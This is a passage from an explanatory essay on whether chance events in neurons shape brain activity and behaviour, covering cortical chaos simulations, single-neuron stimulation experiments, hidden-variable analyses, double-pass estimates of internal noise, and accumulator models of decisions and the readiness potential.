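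If each of the 28 spikes caused another 28 and so on, the fourth round would have more than 600,000 spikes, and every touch of a whisker would cause a seizure. That doesn't happen, presumably because extra spikes also excite inhibitory cells, which suppress spikes elsewhere. The number of spikes can return to normal while the pattern of which cells fire, and when, becomes completely different, as happens in the simulations of Monteforte and Wolf.

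London and colleagues calculated that amplification of this kind must make each cell's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. That is a considerable part of the roughly 15 millivolts between rest and threshold, and many times the 0.3 millivolts that others have measured for channel noise in the cell body. They concluded that the cortex probably relies on firing rates, the number of spikes over some period or group of cells, because exact spike times would be too noisy. Precise timing could still work if many inputs arrived together and produced a large, fast rise in voltage, but the researchers rarely saw such events.

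The calculation depends on theory to get from 28 extra spikes to a few millivolts of noise. Nobody could observe the divergence directly, because that would require returning a rat's brain to an earlier state and letting it run again.

### Restarting a simulated cortex

A computer can rerun a simulated brain from the same starting state. Nolte and colleagues saved the complete state of the 31,346 neurons in their simulated piece of rat cortex at 40 moments, then resumed the simulation twice from each, with different random numbers for the noise. This resembles van Inwagen's replay of history, except that they deliberately changed the chance events.

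The voltages in the two runs separated so quickly that within 20 milliseconds, the typical difference between them was more than half of what it is between two unrelated runs. The correlation between the voltages disappeared about twice as fast. After roughly 400 milliseconds, Nolte and colleagues could no longer distinguish the restarted pairs from unrelated ones by either measure. So someone who knew the exact state of this piece of cortex, but not which synapses were about to fail, could only guess its voltages after less than half a second.

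In the first 40 milliseconds, the remaining similarity between the runs shrank with a time constant of 22.7 milliseconds when measured by the size of the difference and 11.5 milliseconds when measured by correlation. These figures are not the growth time 1/k in the horizon formula, because noise disturbed every cell throughout the run and the difference did not have to grow from a tiny beginning. A single exponential also did not fit the whole course of the divergence.

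To find out whether the network itself was chaotic, the team used the same random numbers in both runs, so that noise could not make them differ, and added one spike to one neuron. The runs still diverged completely, though more slowly than when the noise differed. They also diverged completely after an even smaller disturbance, a current of one picoampere into each cell for a tenth of a millisecond, or about 600 ions per cell. This current initially shifted the spikes of around 108 neurons, mostly by less than 0.05 milliseconds.

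This test had a possible flaw. In the model, a spike uses up a random number at each synapse it reaches, so one extra spike would change the random numbers used for all later spikes at those synapses. Nolte and colleagues therefore repeated the test with synapses that use no random numbers, and the runs diverged in much the same way.

They also tested noise without feedback by recording all the spikes in one run and playing the recording to every neuron, so that no cell's deviations could affect the others. With noise on, the voltages still separated fast, but they ended up less different than in the connected network. With noise off, an extra spike caused only a small disturbance that soon faded. Synaptic noise therefore determines how fast the voltages diverge, and feedback makes the divergence larger.

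Averaging across more than 30,000 cells did not remove all of this variation. The firing rate of the whole population also diverged between runs. However, the number of spikes each cell fired in a second varied less than it would if the spikes came at random. One likely reason is that many cells become harder to excite after they fire. Nolte and colleagues infer that the larger variation in spike counts that experimenters see in living animals comes from outside the local circuit.

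So far the piece of cortex had received no sensory input. The team next gave it simulated input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. They used spikes that other researchers had recorded in anaesthetised rats while moving the rats' whiskers, and 310 simulated fibres delivered the same spikes in every run. Activity now looked almost the same across runs, and a small group of neurons fired at the same times in every run, to within milliseconds.

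The network was still chaotic while it received the input. When Nolte and colleagues restarted it in the middle of the stimulus, the voltages diverged as fast as before. But they diverged only until they were as similar as in any two runs with the same stimulus, because the stimulus kept pushing all the runs towards similar responses.

This effect needed the feedback connections. The thalamus supplied only 7% of the connections to neurons in layer 4 of the cortex, and fewer in the layers below. When the team gave each cell its usual thalamic input but replaced the input from its neighbours with a recording of unstimulated activity, only cells close to the thalamic synapses became more reliable. In the complete network, cells with little direct thalamic input were reliable too. So the connections that amplify noise in the unstimulated cortex also amplify incoming signals.

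How well this worked depended on the balance between excitation and inhibition. Too little calcium made responses less reliable, and too much made the whole network fire in erratic bursts. The calcium concentration that best reproduced the activity of living animals was just below the one at which the bursts began.

The simulation is strong evidence that a detailed cortical circuit can be chaotic, but it covers a small region of a two-week-old rat's brain and depends on many estimated quantities. The identical thalamic input also makes it a best case for reliability, since signals from a real thalamus vary. How far ahead someone can predict the circuit's activity depends on what they know about it. Someone who knows the sensory input can forecast part of the response far beyond the point where knowing the starting state stops being useful.

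### Single cells in awake mice

London and colleagues estimated the effect of one spike from how it changed other cells' voltages. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, watched hundreds of neighbouring cells at once. They used mice whose neurons carried two added proteins, one that makes a cell fire in response to light and one that glows when the cell is active. They shaped a laser beam to hit a single excitatory neuron in the visual cortex for a tenth of a second while the mouse rested, and repeated this about 100 to 150 times per cell. Most trials added one to seven spikes, which is within the range of the cell's normal fluctuations.

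Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other recorded neurons fired significantly more than before, and fewer than 1% fired less. Chance alone would make about 2.5% appear to increase on the test used. A neuron in this part of the cortex connects directly to only 5–8% of its neighbours, too few to explain the 15%, so the effect must have travelled through intermediate cells.

The first few added spikes had the largest effect. The response grew roughly as the number of added spikes raised to the power 0.28, so doubling the spikes increased it by only about 20%. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to a cortex that operates near a critical point, where each active cell triggers about one other on average and activity neither dies out nor grows out of control. Their simulations of such networks produced similar results, but other kinds of network might too.

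When the team stimulated up to ten different neurons in turn, a machine-learning program could tell from the activity of the other cells which one they had stimulated. So for a short time, at least, a few spikes spread in a more orderly way than they would if they simply scrambled the network. The overall variability of the other cells stayed the same.

These results are hard to reconcile with earlier estimates, which Ribeiro and colleagues cite, that a spike in such a cell affects fewer than 1% of its neighbours and mainly inhibits them. They are consistent with London and colleagues' conclusion that the cortex amplifies small disturbances, but they do not show that the disturbances grow exponentially. This is because the experiment measured an average response over many trials, while chaos concerns the difference between two histories that start from almost the same state.

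Something must also keep amplification within bounds. Borjkhani, Sharif and Borjkhani (2026), in *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits*, suggest that the cortex has a capacity for chaos that its own feedback suppresses. Their model has three variables: the activity of excitatory cells, the activity of inhibitory cells, and a background drive from elsewhere in the brain. The original version was chaotic for about 87% of the settings they tried. When they let excitatory activity raise inhibitory activity and added a mechanism that pulls the background drive back to a normal level, the chaos turned into a regular cycle and the variance of the activity fell by 93%.

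This suggests a possible effect of feedback, but it is weak evidence that the effect occurs in the brain. Borjkhani and colleagues took their equations from a model of competing animal populations, and say that the terms do not correspond to particular synaptic mechanisms. When they used the model to drive a simulated neuron, the intervals between its spikes varied by 27% of their average, compared with close to 100% in living cortex. They also cite a different model in which a similar regulating mechanism creates chaos. Even if the average activity of a population followed a regular cycle, the spikes of individual cells could still diverge, as the balanced networks show.

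### Does the growth reach behaviour?

Even if one spike changes the pattern of activity across a region of cortex, the animal might still do the same thing. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, describe a long-standing notion that individual neurons play a negligible role in the activity of a population. On this view, mammals base their decisions on the combined activity of many cells, so adding or removing one spike makes no difference.

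There is a good theoretical reason to think that a group of neurons can carry a reliable signal even when the timing of individual spikes is unpredictable. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* (Boerlin and Denève, 2011) models a group of neurons that together track a moving object, such as a mouse that a cat is chasing. Each neuron fires only if its spike would improve the group's estimate of where the mouse is. If one neuron fires early, the others no longer need to report the same information, so they fire at different times. Many different patterns of spikes can therefore represent the same position. The timing of the spikes is sensitive to the starting state, as in a chaotic network, but the estimate of the mouse's position is robust even to high levels of added noise. If the brain works like this, it could be possible to predict where the cat will jump without predicting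 the individual spikes.

Experiments with rats nevertheless show that one neuron can affect behaviour. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond when they felt a weak electric current that activated many cells in the barrel cortex. They then stimulated a single neuron, and the rats responded significantly more often than in trials without stimulation. The stimulation produced a response in about 5% of trials on average, with large differences between cells. Inhibitory neurons had stronger but more variable effects than excitatory ones.

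Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues found that rats noticed the activity of an excitatory neuron more often when its spikes came at irregular intervals, and when they came at a lower rate (*Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, 2014). The rats seemed to combine information over a few hundred milliseconds or more. Tanke, Borst and Houweling report that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can improve a rat's detection of a touch (*Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, 2018).

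In *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector*, Bernardi, Doron and colleagues (2021) looked for a mechanism that would let rats detect the stimulation of a single neuron. They stimulated one excitatory neuron in a simulated network of 2,600 cells and tried different ways for other cells to detect it. Adding up the network's activity did not reproduce the rats' behaviour. A circuit that compared the present activity with the activity ten milliseconds earlier did much better. It responded to sudden changes, so, as in real rats, an irregular train of spikes was easier to detect than a steady one, and a longer train was hardly easier to detect than a short one. This explains how a single neuron could stand out from the noise of thousands, although nobody has identified such a circuit in a rat.

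A cortex this sensitive might be expected to constantly respond to its own noise as if it were a stimulus. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* (Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga, 2013) suggests a possible solution. The simulated networks were more stable, and no less sensitive to stimulation, when neurons with few incoming connections had many outgoing ones. Such neurons pick up little of the network's noise but can reach many other cells when activated. It is unknown whether the cortex is wired this way.

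These experiments show that a single neuron can affect a mammal's behaviour, but not that a single spike can. Vasquez and colleagues say that the rats detect a train of 10 to 15 spikes, and that they do so slowly and unreliably. The rats had also learned to attend to this kind of signal. According to Bernardi and colleagues, stimulating single cells in the thalamus had no such effect.

The experiments could also miss chaos, because they measure whether stimulation makes a response more frequent, while chaos would mostly change which trials have a response. Suppose a rat responds in 50 of 100 trials, and one extra spike in each trial would cancel ten of those responses and cause ten others. The total would still be 50, so the experimenter would see no effect, even though the spike had changed what the rat did in a fifth of the trials. Detecting this would require running the same trial with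 and without the extra spike from the same brain state, which is possible in a simulation but not in a rat.

No experiment has shown whether a single spike is regularly amplified enough to affect behaviour. The answer probably varies with the situation. When a strong stimulus pushes thousands of cells the same way, rearranging their spikes should make little difference to the outcome. But when a rat can barely tell whether it felt anything, a small change in the total number of spikes could decide whether it responds.

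## How much of the variation in brain activity and behaviour is random?

Feedback can amplify a chance event in one cell, but that does not mean chance causes most of the variation that experimenters record. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, describe a school of thought in which much of the supposed noise reflects hidden variables, such as changes in alertness or small movements. If researchers could measure all these variables, spikes that look random might be predictable.

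A cell's activity can look random to an experimenter who doesn't measure what drives it. Suppose a cell produces exactly 20 spikes in each trial when a mouse moves its whiskers and exactly 10 when the whiskers are still, and the mouse moves them in half of the trials. An experimenter who shows the same picture each time and ignores the whiskers will record an average of 15 spikes with a variance of 25. Neuroscientists often measure this variability with the Fano factor, which is the variance of the count divided by its average. Spikes that occur independently at a fixed average rate have a Fano factor of 1, as do radioactive decays in a lump of radium. This cell's Fano factor is 1.67, so it seems noisier than radioactive decay, although anyone who watched the whiskers could predict every count.

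The variance that an analysis leaves unexplained is only an upper limit on the intrinsic noise in the recorded cells, because it also includes the effects of every cause the experimenter left out, recording errors, and any failure of the statistical model to capture how the measured causes work. Better measurements can lower the limit, but they can't show that only intrinsic noise is left.

### Isolated cells

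One way to exclude hidden variables is to take a cell out of the animal and control all its input. Mainen and Sejnowski did this with slices of rat cortex in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995). They blocked the synapses with drugs so that other cells could not disturb the one they were recording, and injected the same electric current into it about 25 times.

When the current was constant, the number of spikes hardly varied between trials, but their timing drifted. The first spike came at nearly the same moment in every trial, with a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds. By the end of the 900-millisecond pulse, small differences in the intervals between spikes had added up, and the standard deviation for the last spike was 31 milliseconds. Mainen and Sejnowski then made the current fluctuate irregularly, as the combined input from thousands of synapses does in a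 living brain, and repeated the same fluctuations in each trial. The spikes then lined up across trials to within about a millisecond from beginning to end. A sharp rise in the current triggers a spike at a definite moment, so timing errors do not accumulate.

The match was not perfect, since a spike occasionally vanished, appeared or shifted by tens of milliseconds, and one missing spike could disturb the next few. Still, the experiment shows that the mechanism that turns current into spikes adds little noise in most cortical cells. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) provide evidence that this is also true in the living brain. However, Nolte and colleagues point out that some inhibitory cells fire very irregularly even in response to a steady current, because they amplify the noise of their ion channels.

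The drugs in Mainen and Sejnowski's experiment removed what is probably the largest source of intrinsic noise, which weakens the result as evidence that cortical cells are essentially deterministic, although people sometimes cite it for that. In a living brain, the current that reaches a cell's main body comes from synapses that often fail to transmit. Two identical volleys of incoming spikes would therefore produce different currents, and a cell that converts current into spikes very precisely would reproduce that difference in its own spikes.

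### Whiskers and touch

Hires and colleagues looked for hidden variables in behaving animals. They trained mice to locate a pole with a single whisker and filmed the whisker 1,000 times a second, which gave them the time of every touch to the millisecond. They also recorded from 31 excitatory cells in the part of layer 4 of the cortex that receives signals from that whisker. This layer suits the purpose because nearly all of its long-range input comes from the senses, by way of the thalamus. The cells' apparent variability depended heavily on how the team counted the spikes:

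| Spikes counted | Average Fano factor |
|---|---|
| The whole period with the pole in reach, typically 2–3 seconds | 6.57 |
| 38-millisecond windows at random times | 1.59 |
| 38-millisecond windows after a touch | 1.37 |
| The least variable 10-millisecond window soon after a touch | 0.73 |
| The same, comparing only touches of similar speed and force | 0.54 |

Much of the variability over a whole trial arose because the number of times the mice touched the pole, and the way they touched it, varied from trial to trial. But the steepest fall in the table comes from using shorter windows, before the analysis accounts for touch.

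The low figures at the bottom show that these cells rarely produce more than one spike within the same 10 milliseconds, but not that anyone could predict which touches will be followed by a spike in that window. Hires and colleagues conclude that the responses are "almost noiseless", because the variance is close to the smallest possible for whole-number counts. But a cell that produces either one spike or none has a Fano factor of 1 minus its average count, whatever determines which of the two happens. If a fair coin determined it, the average and the Fano factor would both be 0.5. This is the theoretical minimum for that average, even though nobody could predict the next response.

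Spike timing is better evidence for hidden variables. About 71% of the spikes fell in brief windows after a touch, though these windows made up only 15% of the time the mouse spent exploring. Without the video, an experimenter would have seen long silences broken by spikes at irregular moments. The method worked much less well for 11 cells in layer 5, just below, where only 24% of spikes fell in the windows after a touch, which took up 19% of the time. Hires and colleagues think this is because layer 5 cells receive many kinds of input that the experiment did not track. They think these spikes may also prove orderly once somebody tracks those inputs, which is possible but remains a prediction.

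### Movements nobody asked for

Animals in experiments also fidget. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick one of two spouts to report which side a sound or a light was on. They filmed the face and body, used sensors to record other movements, and imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex. They fitted a statistical model that predicted this activity from task events, the movements the task required, and all other movements, such as sniffing, whisking and flexing a hind leg.

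Together these variables predicted 41% of the variance in activity across the cortex. The unrequired movements alone predicted 38%, compared with 18% for the task and 17% for the required movements. These figures add up to more than 41% because the three groups overlap. For example, mice tend to fidget at particular points in the task, so some of the activity can be predicted from either. When Musall and colleagues scrambled only the data on unrequired movements, the share of variance the model predicted fell by 18 percentage points. Scrambling only the task variables reduced it by 3 points. The pattern was similar in more than 13,000 individual neurons, where the full model predicted 37% of the variance.

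Some of the variation in neural activity in the visual cortex of mice is shared between neurons, even when the mice are in darkness. Researchers recorded about 11,000 neurons at once, divided them into two groups and looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell in both. Noise that is independent in each cell cannot produce such patterns. In the 128 strongest patterns, about two-thirds of the variance was common to the two groups, and face movements predicted about a third of this common part.

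The results make it hard to regard differences between trials as mere noise, but they do not show how much of the variation began with random events. Movement and brain activity are correlated, and either can cause the other. If random synaptic failures in a mouse's motor cortex make it twitch, the twitch will appear in the video and statistically account for activity that started with the failures. The variance explained by this kind of model can therefore include some effects of intrinsic noise.

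The remaining 59% is not a measurement of noise either. Musall and colleagues used a linear model, which assumes that effects are proportional to their causes and add together, and a more flexible model might explain more. Their images contained almost no independent noise, since the activity at 500 randomly chosen points predicted nearly 100% of the variance everywhere else. So the variance the model missed was shared by many cells, either because they had the same unmeasured input or because feedback had spread a disturbance among them.

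### States of the brain

Hidden variables can make brain activity look random even when an animal cannot move. Isbister, Reyes-Puerta and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, analysed recordings from anaesthetised rats in which experimenters had deflected a single whisker, typically 200 times in a row. Most cells that responded produced just one spike, and its timing varied from trial to trial. But in many pairs of cells, when one fired late the other did too, even after allowing for the way responses slow with repeated stimulation. The gap between the two spikes also stretched or shrank with the delay, so someone looking for a fixed gap would have missed the pattern and seen only noise. Isbister and colleagues attribute the pattern to trial-to-trial changes in the excitability of the whole region.

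*Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* (2025) applied a model like Musall and colleagues' to a region at the front of the mouse brain. The model explained only 33% of the variance on average, but more than 85% in some neurons.

A model that predicts activity well over seconds may explain a lot of variance without revealing much about intrinsic noise, because a failed synapse changes a cell's voltage for only some milliseconds. Musall and colleagues' model mostly captured slow changes. *Behavior Differentially Shapes Spontaneous Cortical Network Dynamics Across Frequencies* (Meyer-Baese, Jaeger and Keilholz, 2026) reported a related difference between slow and fast activity in awake mice. How long slow patterns persisted depended strongly on what the animal was doing, while fast activity kept a more stable structure.

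In fruit flies, researchers can image all the cells in a large part of the brain. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that most neurons' activity follows running and flailing. These movements leave much of the activity unexplained, but that activity occurs in small clusters of neighbouring cells that may correspond to genetically defined types. Independent noise in each cell would not produce such clusters.

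Nolte and colleagues explain that none of these experiments can settle how much of the variation cortical cells generate themselves, because nobody can yet measure every input to a group of these cells in a living animal and subtract the inputs' effects. Separate runs of their simulated cortex diverged within a fraction of a second, which shows that the cells' own contribution could be large, but only an experiment could establish that it is.

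### Judging the same thing twice

Psychologists study variation in behaviour by measuring how consistent people's answers are. In the double-pass method, a person judges a long series of stimuli, such as faint patterns hidden in visual static, and later judges the same series again without being told it is a repeat. Any difference between the two sets of answers must come from the person, because the stimuli are the same.

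Suppose someone is shown the same stimulus twice, answers "yes" with probability 0.8 each time, and the two answers are independent. The chance of two yeses is 0.64 and the chance of two noes is 0.04, so the answers agree 68% of the time. Someone who knew the stimulus and these probabilities could do no better than always predict "yes", which would be right 80% of the time.

*The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* gives a general version of this calculation. If people repeat their answers on a share x of the trials, the best possible model of how they respond to the stimuli will match their answers on a share between

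x and (1 + √(2x − 1))/2

With x = 0.68, this is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if the answer is equally uncertain for every stimulus, as in the example, and 68% if 36% of the stimuli always get the same answer and the other 64% are equally likely to get either answer.

Researchers also use the two passes to estimate the size of the internal noise. They assume that each judgement depends on a quantity in the brain, such as how strongly a pattern seems present, and that the person answers "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. They also assume that this quantity has an external part, which varies with the stimulus and so is the same on both passes, and an internal part, which varies independently each time. They can then calculate the ratio of the internal part's standard deviation to the external part's from how often people answer correctly and how often they give the same answer on both passes.

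Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, review earlier estimates. An early experiment by Burgess and Colborne found a ratio of about 0.75. Neri, in *How inherently noisy is human sensory processing?* (2010), found an average of 1.35 over a wide range of tasks, but about 0.8 for the simplest ones. A ratio of 0.75 means that 36% of the variance in the quantity is internal, and a ratio of 1.35 means that 65% is. *Quantitative assessment of intrinsic noise for visually guided behaviour in zebrafish*, which adapts the method to fish, puts the human ratio at roughly 1 for stimuli that people can barely detect. These ratios depend on the stimuli. Doubling the external variation would halve the ratio if the internal noise stayed the same.

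Diependaele and colleagues applied the method to reading, using existing data in which 39 Dutch speakers decided whether thousands of strings of letters were real words. Block 50 repeated the 500 strings of block 1, for most people several weeks later. The participants gave the same answer both times for 83% of the strings, which by the formula means that a perfect model of their responses to the strings could predict between 83% and 91% of their answers. Agreement was 90% for non-words and 76% for words, and for the rarest words it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The ratio of internal to external noise was about 0.6.

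Reaction times were much less consistent, with a ratio of about 1.8. Diependaele and colleagues assume that a reaction time is the sum of an external and an internal part. On that assumption, the stimulus accounts for about 24% of the variance (1/(1 + 1.8²)), and an optimal model, which would contain the stimulus's effect without the noise, could explain that much. They put the limit at only about 8%, but that is how much of the variance in one pass can be predicted from the other, and both passes are noisy.

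"Internal noise" in these experiments means everything about the person that differs between the two passes. Some of it is not random even in an everyday sense. By block 50, the Dutch speakers had become 5% more accurate on words and 2% less accurate on non-words, so they seem to have become slightly more inclined to answer "word". Moods, fatigue and wandering attention would also count as internal noise. Brain rhythms may be another source. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (2026) compared people's consistency at different points in their alpha waves, which repeat about ten times a second, and concluded that internal noise changes over each cycle. Someone who could see the rhythm would therefore predict people's answers better than someone who knew only the stimulus.

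### Random and systematic mistakes

A person can also make mistakes without any noise, by following a poor rule. Someone who always judges large objects to be heavier will be wrong about a large box of feathers every time. Such errors look much like random ones in an experiment that shows each stimulus once, but a double-pass experiment can distinguish them because a faulty rule produces the same wrong answer twice.

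Chin and Burge (2019) used this to study how people judge the speed of moving natural images. They built a model of the best possible way to estimate speed and fixed its settings using earlier experiments. Without further adjustment, the model predicted how consistently people would answer when they saw the same clips again. They conclude that people's calculations are nearly optimal, and that people's mistakes come almost entirely from the variability of the images and from internal noise.

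It is less clear where the noise enters. Memory Key's *It’s not the noise in the brain* describes an experiment in which rats and people made decisions about series of clicks. Their errors occurred when two clicks overlapped, and the researchers concluded that the noise was in the sensory input, not in the adding up of evidence. They also believed they had ruled out noise in memory. In contrast, *Forgetting in visual working memory* (2022) used a version of the double-pass method and attributes the fading of remembered visual features to internal noise. Both could be right, because the tasks place different demands on memory.

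Some of the supposed noise may not come from nerve cells. Ng, Pham and colleagues, in *Internal noise may not be so internal*, point out that every eye has small optical errors that blur the image before it reaches the nervous system. An experimenter who ignores this blur will overestimate how much of the stimulus reaches the brain, and may wrongly attribute the loss to noise in the brain.

### Flies with nothing to look at

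In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues glued fruit flies to a small hook inside an evenly lit white cylinder and measured how hard each fly tried to turn as it beat its wings for half an hour. The flies kept making sudden attempts to turn left or right, at irregular intervals. These attempts could not have been responses to changes in the flies' surroundings, because the surroundings stayed the same and nothing a fly did altered what it saw.

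Maye and colleagues tested whether simple random noise could produce these intervals:

- Turns that occur independently at a constant average rate, like radium decays, would rarely be separated by very long gaps. The flies had too many of them.
- If the average rate itself drifts at random, long gaps become more common, and a simulation of this kind matched the flies' mixture of short and long gaps. But the order of the gaps also mattered in the flies. When the team shuffled them, a measure of the sequence's structure changed in a way that it did not in the simulation.
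- A chain of random processes, each of which sets the rate of the next, can produce gaps that depend on gaps long before. The version fitted to the flies still had weaker long-range correlations than they did.

Maye and colleagues then used one part of each recording to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, forecast the turning force better than linear ones. They concluded that the fly's brain contains an unstable nonlinear process that starts turns, with some added noise.

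This is good evidence against the particular kinds of randomness that Maye and colleagues tested, but it does not distinguish chance from hidden causes in general. A nonlinear process with noise is still stochastic, and nobody recorded the cells that produced the behaviour. Their computer model could reproduce either the appearance of a fly's recording or its nonlinear signature, but not both at once. They call the flies' behaviour "indeterministic", meaning that nobody could predict it exactly. They add that the processes behind it "may very well be deterministic", so the experiment does not support indeterminism as a claim about the laws of nature.

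### The same genes, different animals

Animals can also differ from one another even when their genes and surroundings seem to be the same. Fruit flies of a single inbred strain, raised in the same conditions, vary in how often they turn left at a fork. Each fly tends to keep its bias for life but does not pass it on to its offspring. The Amazon molly is a fish that reproduces by cloning itself. Young mollies raised alone in matching tanks from birth still come to differ consistently in how active they are.

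Chance molecular events as the nervous system grows are a plausible cause. For instance, a nerve fibre might reach one target slightly before another and form a lasting connection. But matched surroundings are never identical, and a small difference in an egg's yolk or a tank's temperature could have the same effect. The hidden-variable objection therefore applies to these experiments too.

Even if these differences begin by chance, they can make behaviour easier to predict. A newly hatched fly gives no outward sign of which way it will prefer to turn. Once it has turned left at 70 forks out of 100, an observer who predicts left will usually be right.

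## When does noise settle a decision, and how well can decisions be predicted?

Many human decisions are even easier to predict than which way a fly will turn. Someone choosing between a cup of tea and a cup of vinegar will take the tea, whichever synapses happen to fail at that moment. Noise can settle a decision only if the other influences on it are nearly balanced, and a simple model shows how close that balance must be.

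### Adding up evidence

A driver who sees a dim shape in fog may need to combine several glances to judge whether it is a car. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) describes the model that psychologists often use for such judgements. In this model, the brain keeps a running total of the evidence, and the person responds when the total reaches a threshold. At each moment the total changes by a constant amount, which represents the average strength of the evidence, plus a random amount, which represents noise in the stimulus and in the nervous system.

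If there are two options, the total starts at zero and has a bound on each side, at B and −B. It drifts towards the favoured bound at an average rate m, while noise pushes it back and forth. Let s be the standard deviation of the random part after one unit of time. The chance that the total reaches the favoured bound first is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2mB/s²))

With s and B both equal to 1, three values of the drift give these results:

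| Drift m | Chance of the favoured choice | Chance of choosing the same way twice | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 61% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 0.48 |

The amount of noise is the same in every row. With no drift, noise settles every decision, but with a drift of 2 it overturns the favoured choice only about once in 55 times. Noise also affects the choice less when someone waits for more evidence. With a drift of 0.5, doubling the distance between the bounds raises the chance of the favoured choice from 73% to 88%, but the decision takes more than three times as long.

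The model also shows how a decision can become more predictable while it is under way. Suppose the drift is zero and an observer can read the running total, x, before it reaches either bound. The chance that it will reach the upper bound first is then (B + x)/(2B). This is 50% at the start, 60% when the total is a fifth of the way to the upper bound, and 75% when it is halfway there. The running total already includes the effect of past noise, so only future noise makes the forecast uncertain.

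### Networks that fall into a choice

Neuroscientists have tried to work out how nerve cells could produce something like a running total. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a network with one group of excitatory cells for each of two options. Cells in the same group strongly excite one another and also drive inhibitory cells, which suppress the other group. A group that gets ahead therefore tends to get further ahead, until it is firing fast and the other is nearly silent.

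Each of these end states is an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that similar patterns move towards. Rolls compares the network to a landscape with three hollows, one for the undecided state and one for each choice. The undecided state stays stable even after the options appear, so the network leaves it only when noise pushes it out.

Rolls and Gustavo Deco simulated such a network with 500 cells, 40 of them in each of the two groups. For two seconds the cells fired spontaneously. Then both groups received the same small increase in input, and each won about half the time. On average, the group that went on to win had already been firing slightly faster before the increase. From this earlier firing alone, Rolls and Deco could predict the winner in more than 68% of runs.

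The early spikes were unrelated to the options, which had not yet appeared. They gave one group a small lead by chance, and the network's feedback preserved some of it. The predictions failed in the other runs because later spikes reversed the lead. This result depends on the options being equal. If one group had received much stronger input, a small lead for the other would rarely have mattered.

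Whether noise settles a decision also depends on the size of the network, since independent noise averages out over many cells. Relative to its average, the activity of 4,096 cells fluctuates about a third as much as that of 500. But *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain* (Webb, Rolls and colleagues, 2011) cites the group's earlier simulations, in which noise still affected choices in a network of 4,096 cells with 4,096 connections each. A cortical cell receives about 4,000 to 9,000 connections from excitatory cells in its own network, so networks in the brain may not be large enough to average the noise away.

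Webb and colleagues then made the simulated cells' firing rates more realistic. Most such models give every active cell the same firing rate, but in the brain a few cells fire fast and many fire slowly. Networks with this uneven pattern left the undecided state sooner, which indicates more noise. One explanation is that a few busy cells carry much of the signal, so the network in effect averages over fewer cells. Webb and colleagues point out that the extra noise has the benefit of making decisions faster.

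Based on these models, Rolls suggests in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) that it is wise to make a decision at least three times when the odds are almost equal, because noise may sway a single attempt. But the gain is small in these cases. Someone who picks the better option 55% of the time would pick it 57% of the time by going with the majority of three independent attempts, while someone who picks it 73% of the time would improve to 82%. People who remember their first answer are also not making independent attempts.

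### The readiness potential

In the best-known experiments on human decisions, participants have no reason to prefer one option or one moment to another, so if noise ever settles what people do, it should do so in these experiments.

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked a handful of volunteers to make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. The volunteers watched a fast-moving clock pointer and, after each movement, reported where it had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Researchers already knew that the voltage over the brain's motor areas slowly becomes more negative for a second or more before such movements, a change called the readiness potential. Libet found that the readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge, and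 many people concluded that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding.

One objection is that the volunteers had consciously decided to move when they agreed to do the task, before the readiness potential began. According to *The performance of mind* (2026), only their awareness of exactly when they would move came late.

Libet also did not forecast movements. The readiness potential appears when many recordings are aligned to the moment of movement and averaged. The average shows what usually happens before a movement, but not how often the same voltage change happens without one.

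Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that the averaging itself could produce much of the readiness potential. Suppose a river's level rises and falls irregularly. If an engineer lines up the records of every flood at the moment the river overflowed and averages them, the average will show a steady rise beforehand. But the floods were not inevitable when the rise began, since similar rises at other times subsided. Similarly, if people move when fluctuating brain activity happens to cross a threshold, the average activity before a movement will seem to build up towards it.

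Their model is a version of the running total with a single threshold and a leak. In each short interval Δt, the total x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is a constant push representing the participant's general intention to move soon, and k is the rate at which x leaks away. Without noise, x would rise to I/k and stay there. With the values Schurger and colleagues used, I/k is below the threshold, so the model produces a movement only with noise.

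They repeated Libet's task with 16 people and chose the model's settings to match how long the participants waited before moving. Without further adjustment, the model reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential, taken from the 14 participants who had a measurable one, from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement, with a squared correlation of 0.96. On this account, the decision happens when the total crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. The participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press on average, so the puzzling gap in Libet's results largely disappears.

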